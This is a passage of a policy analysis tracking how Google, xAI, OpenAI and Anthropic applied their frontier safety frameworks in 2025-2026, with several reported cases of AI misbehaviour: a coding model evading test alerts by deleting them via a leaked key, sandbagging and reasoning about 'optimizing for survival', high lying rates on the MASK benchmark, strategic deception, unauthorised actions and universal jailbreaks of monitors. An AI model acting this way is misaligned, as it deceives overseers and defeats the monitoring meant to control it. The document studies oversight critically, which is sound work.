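- An automated system reviews conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists.
- Google can disable the accounts of people it finds misusing the model.
- Testers keep trying to break the protections, including with universal jailbreaks.

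Google also stated that its security already matched RAND level 2. It wrote a safety case based on the safeguards and the attack tests, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch.

Google produced a safety case for Deep Think although the alert did not require one. Version 2.0 of its framework required a safety case only for a model that had reached a CCL, and Google had not decided whether Deep Think had. Google nevertheless wrote that it had produced the safety case "as per" the framework. In May, by contrast, Anthropic had described the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although its policy required them.

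Google disclosed much less than Anthropic or OpenAI about how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic published a redacted version of its safeguards report, and OpenAI published the rates at which its model and monitors caught dangerous requests. Google disclosed that the council had reviewed a safety case for releasing the model, but it did not publish the safety case, any failure rates or the number of jailbreaks its testers found, so readers cannot judge whether the case was sound.

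### New definitions, then Gemini 3 Pro

On 22 September, seven weeks after the Deep Think launch, Google replaced the framework with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). Under the new version, a model reaches the weapons CCL if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Cyber Uplift Level 1 also depends on expected severe harm, and no longer on a tenfold reduction in cost.

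The new definitions are broader in some respects. The weapons CCL now covers attackers with moderate resources, and Google measures cyber uplift against a world without generative AI rather than against the AI tools of 2024. But a model's abilities are no longer enough to meet a definition, because Google must also estimate how much harm would follow. It later acknowledged that such estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. An unpublished estimate of expected harm is also much harder for outsiders to dispute than a claim about whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper.

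In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described this as sharpening the definitions to reserve the strictest treatment for the most critical threats. They also announced a CCL for harmful manipulation and wrote that Google would review safety cases before large internal deployments of models able to speed up AI research.

Google first applied the new definitions to a major model in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025. The report concludes that Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL.

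| Area | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Substantial uplift in some stages; alert reached, CCL not ruled out | Minimal uplift over the web; alert not reached |
| Hard cyber challenges | 4 of 12 solved; alert reached | 11 of 12 solved, and 0 of 13 in a newer set; alert reached |
| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
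| Awareness of its own situation | 3 of 11 challenges solved | 3 of 11 challenges solved |
| Acting without detection | 1 of 4 challenges solved | 1 of 4 challenges solved |

The cyber result shows a large improvement, though the scores are not strictly comparable. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. Google gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge, while Gemini 3 Pro got 75 attempts and extra tools such as web search. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 64 percent of the time with 50 attempts and 78 percent of the time with 75. Google acknowledged the problem and said it cared more about finding out what its newest model could do than about consistent comparisons.

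Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the old challenges, so Google's finding that it was below the CCL rested mainly on the newer set. These challenges simulate complete attacks, in which the model must break into one system, explore the network and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. This is good evidence that it could not yet carry out such attacks alone, but Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got. A model that fails at the last stage is much closer to the CCL than one that fails at the first, and it could already save a human attacker a great deal of work.

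The weapons result is harder to interpret because Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro had not, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on a set of laboratory biology questions and showed no significant change in troubleshooting virology experiments. Google attributed the difference in threshold results to the new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

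The evidence had changed as well as the definition. Experts now compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers at each stage of an attack with a prepared summary of information available online. They found that the model mostly saved time and revealed little that was new. Outside testers found that it could help trained users work faster, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Testers gave it the second-lowest of four ratings for potential misuse involving nuclear and radiological weapons. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone.

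In the same report, Google announced that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the weapons CCL. It did not publish the analysis or say whether it had used the old definition or the new one. The choice matters because Deep Think might have met the definition in force at its launch but not the one that replaced it. Google did at least announce a conclusion, whereas Anthropic does not appear to have announced a decision on Opus 4.

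Google kept its weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It also said that when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. Version 3.0 does not spell out this rule, which resembles Anthropic's default for doubtful cases.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's specialists thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was still poor at understanding its situation and avoiding detection. In a manipulation study with 610 people, the model was more persuasive than printed arguments on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

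The report is longer and more systematic than the Deep Think card, but less specific about who approved the launch and how secure the weights were. Google wrote that it did so through its "internal decision making processes", without naming a council. It listed general security measures but did not say which RAND level they met.

### The February 2026 update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark's organisers supplied and verified the results.

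Version 3.0 requires a new risk assessment if an updated model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies, asked Google whether it had published one. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When the group asked again, Google replied that further safety tests had shown the model was safe to release.

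A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the previous model's evaluation.

Google's first answer is weak even if Deep Think was running on the old model. Google fully tested the previous Deep Think in August 2025 because it performed so differently from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models, and the gap on ARC-AGI-2 was far larger than the gaps Google reported then. The clause in version 3.0 covers performance in general, and Google listed reasoning among the abilities it would measure to decide whether a new assessment was necessary. The ARC-AGI-2 gap is therefore relevant even if abstract puzzles have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks and a mode that thinks for longer will naturally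 score higher.

The second answer is better because the framework requires Google to assess the risk but not to publish the result. If the additional evaluations amounted to a proper risk assessment, Google complied. The only public evidence that they did is the spokesperson's statement, and no results are public. If Gallagher is right about a new model, Google had to conduct an assessment anyway, because version 3.0 requires one for the first external release of every new frontier model. The evidence does not establish that Google broke its framework, but Google did give an incomplete answer to a direct question about compliance.

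Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the model's card by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents.

### April 2026: tracked levels and a narrower duty to retest

On 17 April, two months after the dispute, Google published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which changed the clause at issue. A material increase in performance now requires a new assessment only if Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 had given this possibility as the reason for the rule, not as a condition. Google could now accept that Deep Think had improved enormously and still decide that no assessment was due. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the change.

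Other changes made the framework stricter. The largest added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the weapons TCL if its help to attackers creates a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. Google must then assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and a governance body must accept that risk before external release. Google still requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL.

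A model reaches the second TCL when it understands its situation and evades oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Version 2.0 defined a CCL in almost the same words. In version 3.0, Google reduced that CCL to an illustration, with no criteria for accepting the risk. As a TCL, it ranks lower than it did in 2025 but again carries a duty, because Google must periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches it, including the risk from using the model internally.

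| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible responses to an alert | Safeguards, more tests, or a hold on deployment or development | Safeguards or more tests | Safeguards, or an updated alert threshold |
| Safety case due before | General availability | Any external deployment | Any external deployment |
| Who approves it | A corporate governance body | The "appropriate governance function" | The "appropriate governance function" |
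| Security for weapons and cyber CCLs | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

Requiring a safety case before any external deployment closed a gap, because Google can no longer postpone the safety case by calling a release a preview. Version 3.1 still lets Google skip the full capability assessment for small releases to trusted groups if a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The higher security level brings the range of attackers Google defends against closer to the range in Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard.

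The change to alerts, by contrast, could loosen the framework. Earlier versions let Google adjust an alert threshold if rapid progress had made its safety margin too small. Version 3.1 keeps that option and adds another. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold", which in that case would naturally mean raising it. This could be sensible if the old threshold was too low, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger.

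### Google's statements in July and October 2026

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that Google would not launch a model if it was reaching a CCL and "we didn't have the appropriate mitigations". Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* also paraphrases her as saying that "that threshold" had not yet been reached.

The phrase could mean that no Gemini model had reached a CCL, or only that none had reached one without adequate safeguards. The first reading fits Google's published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the second, a model could have reached a CCL and gone on sale with safeguards. King's promise not to launch is also more explicit than the alerts section of version 3.1. That section no longer mentions a hold on deployment, though under the framework Google still cannot release a model externally until a governance body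 accepts the risk.

Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who received a version without the usual guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

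Such a release depends almost entirely on vetting, because the model will not refuse requests. Version 3.1's exemption for small, trusted groups is meant for this kind of case. The framework leaves Google to judge whether a cyber model without guardrails counts as low-risk when only a few defenders can use it.

On 13 October, about two weeks after the announcement, Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on its approach to Argon's safety and security. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, covers topics that the Deep Think card omitted. In one chapter, Google examines whether its safeguards cover the right requests and how well they resist jailbreaks, with separate results for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The report also assesses Argon against the new TCLs. Google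 found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This finding places Argon below the CCL for acceleration, which requires AI progress as a whole to speed up substantially.

### Good warning or movable line

The cyber alert has worked much as an early warning should. After Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered it, Google tested more often. Google also expected its challenges to become too easy and had a harder set built, so it could still test Gemini 3 Pro after the model solved nearly all the old ones.

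Four models in a row reached the cyber alert threshold between 2025 and February 2026. An alert signals only a possibility, so none of these warnings was necessarily wrong, but outsiders learn little from repeated alerts unless they can see that models are getting closer to the CCL. Neither the Deep Think card nor the Gemini 3 Pro report gives the score that triggers the alert or the score that would indicate the CCL. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly criticized the frameworks of five developers, including Google, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

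The weapons alert gives more reason to suspect that the threshold is movable, because Google changed the definition after one model reached the alert threshold and then found that a generally more capable model had not. Google kept its safeguards, so the change did not immediately reduce protection. But under version 2.0, it was an alert that obliged Google to have an approved response plan. Without an alert, the weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro were a precaution that Google could relax without breaking its framework.

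Google may well have been right that the old definition exaggerated the danger, and the new evidence from experts and outside testers supports that view. Google could have made its case much more convincing by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the weapons alert under version 2.0, which had been in force only two months earlier.

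## August 2025 to February 2026: disputes over whether a threshold applied

The dispute over Google's Deep Think was about whether an update was big enough to require a new risk assessment. The disputes at xAI and OpenAI were about whether a rule covered a model at all. In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, released a coding model that lied on a test far more often than xAI's framework allowed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the protections against a misbehaving model that OpenAI's framework seemed to require.

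### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 (xAI, 2025) covered only models the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six to publish it. The update, the *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), allowed a model to be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

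MASK separates lying from being wrong. The tester asks the model a question in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, asks again neutrally to find out what it believes, and compares the answers. For example, a model playing a drug company's press officer is lying if it denies a side effect that it describes when asked neutrally. If it wrongly believes that the drug has no side effects and says so both times, it is mistaken but honest. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines lying as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true".

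The MASK limit applies to a model's behaviour, not its capabilities. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer usually leaves the capability in place and adds safeguards. If a model lies too often, the developer can retrain it or change its instructions, and withhold it until the score falls. xAI put the limit in its chapter on loss of control, reasoning that a tendency to deceive could make losing control of a model more likely. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie in 49 percent of the test cases and still pass.

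### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9 percent. xAI counted an answer as a lie only if the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it, so merely evasive answers did not raise the figure. The company suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It concluded that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant.

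xAI's card never mentions the threshold, although Gallagher summarises it as claiming that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Someone who read only the card would not learn that xAI had set a limit or that the model had exceeded it.

The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the framework makes no exception to the MASK limit for coding models. xAI discounted the result because it did not expect the model to be commonly used for general-purpose chat. This explanation also conflicts with another passage in the card, where xAI wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had used on Grok 4. It ran MASK without the software that turns the model into a coding agent.

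Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with agents. A coding agent can edit files and run commands, so a false report about what it has done could do real damage. MASK does not test for that kind of lie, so the score of 71.9 percent is weak evidence of how often the model would misreport its work, but xAI had chosen MASK as its measure.

xAI's framework did contain a better defence. It said that for some types of release, the benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. A coding model could arguably qualify, but xAI's example was a model with dangerous cyber skills released only to trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 through outside partners and its business API. xAI also did not weigh any benefits against the MASK result in the card.

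xAI could also have argued that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It scored below Grok 4 on every test of dual-use knowledge and skill, and solved 22.5 percent of 40 hacking challenges. xAI had noted in its framework that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model with strong hacking skills. These points support the company's view that the overall risk was low, but under the framework, low capability does not excuse a high rate of lying.

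xAI most likely broke its own rule. The main doubt comes from the framework's loose drafting, which introduces the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". The company can hardly have forgotten the limit, because it was preparing the framework and the model at the same time. In its launch announcement, xAI disclosed that it had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic".

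The LessWrong post also noted that xAI did not report whether the model met the other condition, on restricted biology and chemistry questions. The card gives an answer rate of zero, but for a different test, which covers a broad range of serious crimes. The post called the thresholds in both conditions "near-meaningless" and compliance with them poor evidence of safety.

### Scores just under the limit

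A later model, Grok 4 Fast, narrowly met xAI's limit on dishonesty when it reasoned before answering, but exceeded it when it did not. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page by Microsoft, which also offers the model, gives dishonesty rates of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. Microsoft recommended turning reasoning on to reduce the problem, which implies that customers could leave it off.

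For the next release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, Gallagher reports an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". This must be a mistake for "dishonesty rate", because the threshold is a maximum rate of lying. The score barely meets the limit, and xAI had not built in a margin for error. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so the model's underlying rate could easily be above 50 percent.

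By April 2026, xAI was using a modified version of MASK. It was also penalising its models during training for harmful tendencies, with another language model judging how serious each case was. The 2025 framework allowed xAI to revise its benchmarks, but a limit of one half may be stricter or looser on a different version of the test. By then, xAI had issued a successor, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), which still listed a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours xAI evaluates.

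### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI rated that coding model below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

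A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It might do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software vulnerabilities. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and used one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
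|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Professional-level hacking challenges | Equal | Equal |
| Working consistently | 34 challenges based on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning line on all three measures. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, scoring only three percentage points below GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI made three attempts at each of the 34 challenges, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

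The improvement on the simulated networks was much larger, although OpenAI counted a network as solved if the model succeeded in one of 16 attempts. In one exercise, the model set off security alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had unintentionally left in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. This showed that the model could find and disable monitoring, though it was not disobeying instructions, because the exercise called for it to evade defences.

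Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another Irregular test, which required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI could have used that failure to argue for a lower rating. Instead, it treated the model as High as a precaution, as it had done with ChatGPT Agent.

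### Protection against misuse

OpenAI reused the main safeguards it had built for biology, including the two-stage monitor. Misuse is harder to police in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. OpenAI therefore gave logged-in users access to the advanced capabilities by default. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI could also redirect some risky requests to a weaker model.

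In 1,375 hours of attacks on the monitor, testers using earlier models found six universal jailbreaks. A separate campaign found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it got a prohibited answer for about 78 percent of the requests tested. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its testers had found, because other layers of protection remained and it would repair the weaknesses. Repeated attempts would give OpenAI more chances to spot an attacker's account.

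The High standard also covers security, but OpenAI again described its controls in only a few sentences. Those sentences still refer to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI evidently copied them from the July 2025 card.

### The rule on misaligned models

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards "against misalignment", which means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that meet the High standard before "large-scale internal deployment". The rule covers internal use because a model that is good at hacking might break through the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

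An appendix describes claims that OpenAI can make to meet this standard. The company can show that the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, that its values are sound, or that it reliably follows instructions. It can also show that oversight detects and prevents harmful actions, or that the model has no access to the systems it would need. As with misuse, every plausible route to harm needs at least one such claim.

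OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. The company did not claim to have met the standard by other means.

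Instead, OpenAI added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every model with High cyber capability before internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something as serious as a major cyberattack.

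### Testing the readings against the text

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, came to the same conclusion.

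The framework contains some support for both sides.

| Part of the framework | Content | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, description of the risk | Models could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Cybersecurity, required safeguards | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | Critics |
| Long-range autonomy, "potential response" | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mostly critics |
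| Appendix on misalignment | Lack of autonomy is one way to meet the standard | Critics |

OpenAI had some basis in the framework for linking the safeguards to autonomy. The framework describes the danger as a combination of hacking skill and long-range autonomy, and it is natural to think that a safeguard should apply only where the danger exists. The safeguards also appear in a column headed "guidelines". Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the new version, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cyber models but added "probably", so the point was not clear to every outsider even then.

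The critics still have the better case. The word "require" introduces the safeguard, and no condition about autonomy follows it. The appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading, because it lets OpenAI satisfy the duty by showing that a model lacks autonomy. That option would have little point if the duty applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The rules make more sense if every High cyber model needs a safeguards case, and evidence that the model cannot act alone is one way to make it.

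OpenAI could therefore have complied without building new protections if it had been able to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the relevant autonomy. The dispute is mainly about the burden of proof. Critics say OpenAI must either show that the model lacks this autonomy or protect against it, while OpenAI's reading is that it doesn't have to do either until it finds that the model has the autonomy.

Nolan describes the missing safeguards as due "before deployment", but the cyber rule requires them for large-scale use inside OpenAI. Any breach could therefore have begun before the public launch, and delaying the launch would not have fixed it. OpenAI did not argue that its internal use was too limited to count.

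The duty was worded more firmly than much of the framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (September 2025), Coggins, Daniell and colleagues had analysed which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages, and found that it does not guarantee any mitigation practice. OpenAI's note, published in a system card on the day the company released the model concerned, made another apparent requirement conditional.

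### A duty that depends on an uncertain measurement

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" or a settled threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the point, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

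OpenAI's judgement may have been correct. Acting independently for hours is not the same as carrying out a devastating attack without direction, and the model's failure in Irregular's multi-stage test suggests that it could not do the latter. The system card also contains evidence that points the other way:

- OpenAI concluded from the simulated attacks that the model had "improved long-horizon autonomy".
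- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research when told to do so, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on inability.

Apollo found little covert deception overall, but the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Low scores on substitute tests are therefore less reassuring. For models that underperform on purpose, the framework recommends better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate of their capabilities.

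OpenAI could not tell whether the model had reached its High threshold in cybersecurity, so it applied the misuse safeguards. It also could not robustly measure long-range autonomy, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the misalignment safeguards. Under the standard it used for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have had to either rule out long-range autonomy or have those safeguards in place.

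A developer has a great deal of discretion when its duty depends on a capability it cannot measure well. It also has less reason to build better tests, because they could only add to its obligations, although OpenAI did say it was working on them. A default like Anthropic's for doubtful cases would reverse that incentive. Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold has been reached, because they see the substitute scores but not the experts' reasoning.

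In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a different model, which could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, after it took actions that users had not authorised. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the problem by monitoring a limited internal rollout, and that its existing tests had not revealed it. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it supports the framework's original approach of having protections in place before wide internal use.

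### Whether OpenAI changed the wording

OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have done so by August 2026, when it was revising the framework more broadly. Meanwhile, the question no longer concerned only coding models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

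OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The document has a cyber tier with almost the same definition as High, but does not attach the disputed safeguards to it. It has separate tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy and ability to deceive, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. As a general rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside this document, including where its practices go beyond the law.

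## February 2026: Anthropic replaces its threshold rules

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had to judge a model's autonomy without a good test for it. In early February 2026, at about the time OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and decided that the model fell short of AI R&D-4, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic could no longer rule the threshold out with automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Less than three weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced its policy with one that has no such threshold.

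### Whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company worried that such a model might speed up AI development until nobody could assess the risks in time, or might sabotage Anthropic from within. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model at this level needed ASL-3 security, which the company already had. It also needed an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from a misaligned model and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

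Until November 2025, automated tests were enough to show that Anthropic's models had not reached the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, exceeded most of the limits Anthropic had set for these tests. Anthropic argued that the tests cover short, well-defined tasks, whereas a junior researcher has to work with colleagues for weeks on loosely defined problems. It therefore also asked 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool, to spend over two hours trying the model on their own research.

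| Measure | Limit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level code, best result | 100 times | 252 times | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 16.5 times | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 69% | 66% |
| Employees who thought it could replace a junior researcher | Half (Opus 4.5 only) | 0 of 18 | 5 of 16 at first, 0 after follow-up |
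| Median estimate of employees' productivity with the model | 3 times (Opus 4.5 only) | 2 times | 2 times |

The limit for the Opus 4.5 survey was lenient. Anthropic would have counted the result as evidence against a crossing even if eight of the 18 respondents had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, though that many votes would have strongly suggested that it might. Two respondents called the model a nearly complete replacement, with caveats, but none thought it had reached the threshold.

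For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed a broader group of employees and set no limit in advance. It asked whether three months of work on better tools would more likely than not turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this, but in their first answers, eleven had said it was unlikely, three had said it was likely, and two had said the model could already do the job.

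Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, because several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The check was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so nobody would have corrected any who misread the question in the opposite direction.

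Other evidence indicated that the model fell short. It failed at a significant number of real tasks inside the company that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward, and employees said it struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. On the other hand, it achieved its record 427-fold speedup on the coding task with experimental software built around the model, while its best result with Anthropic's standard software was 190-fold. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and it took the gap between the model's two results as a sign that current tools were holding the model back. It called its case that the model fell short "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone".

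Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing the model. A misaligned model could have exploited this to influence its own test results. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model.

### A report in place of a finding

Anthropic did not write a full affirmative case for Opus 4.5. It had already published a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4, which assessed the danger that the model would act against the company's interests, and believed it could make at least as strong an argument for Opus 4.5. It also promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, to comply with its policy without "making difficult calls about edge cases".

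Anthropic kept this promise for Opus 4.6. It said it had prepared the report by the launch, and it published it on 10 February, a few days later. METR (2026) reviewed the report using nonpublic evidence from Anthropic and METR's own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

Under version 2.2, doubtful cases counted as crossings, and a "gray zone" with an unclear margin sounds like a doubtful case. This matters little in practice for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had both the required security and a report designed to serve as the affirmative case. Whether Anthropic met its obligations for Opus 4.5 is less clear. If the evidence on that model was also insufficient, Anthropic was required to write a document that it had only said it could write. But Opus 4.5 had barely passed some of the limits, and the employees' answers about it were clearer than those about Opus 4.6.

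Anthropic had more at stake in its judgement on weapons because it expected the next threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had never defined. In one trial, biology experts used Claude to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. They averaged 5.6 critical errors out of a possible 18 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.6 group had a day less to work. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, which it believed better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory.

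Neither model would have crossed the old threshold, so the change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6. But it let later models advance much further before crossing the new one. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower limit on all six tasks in a computational biology test. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4 but admitted substantial uncertainty.

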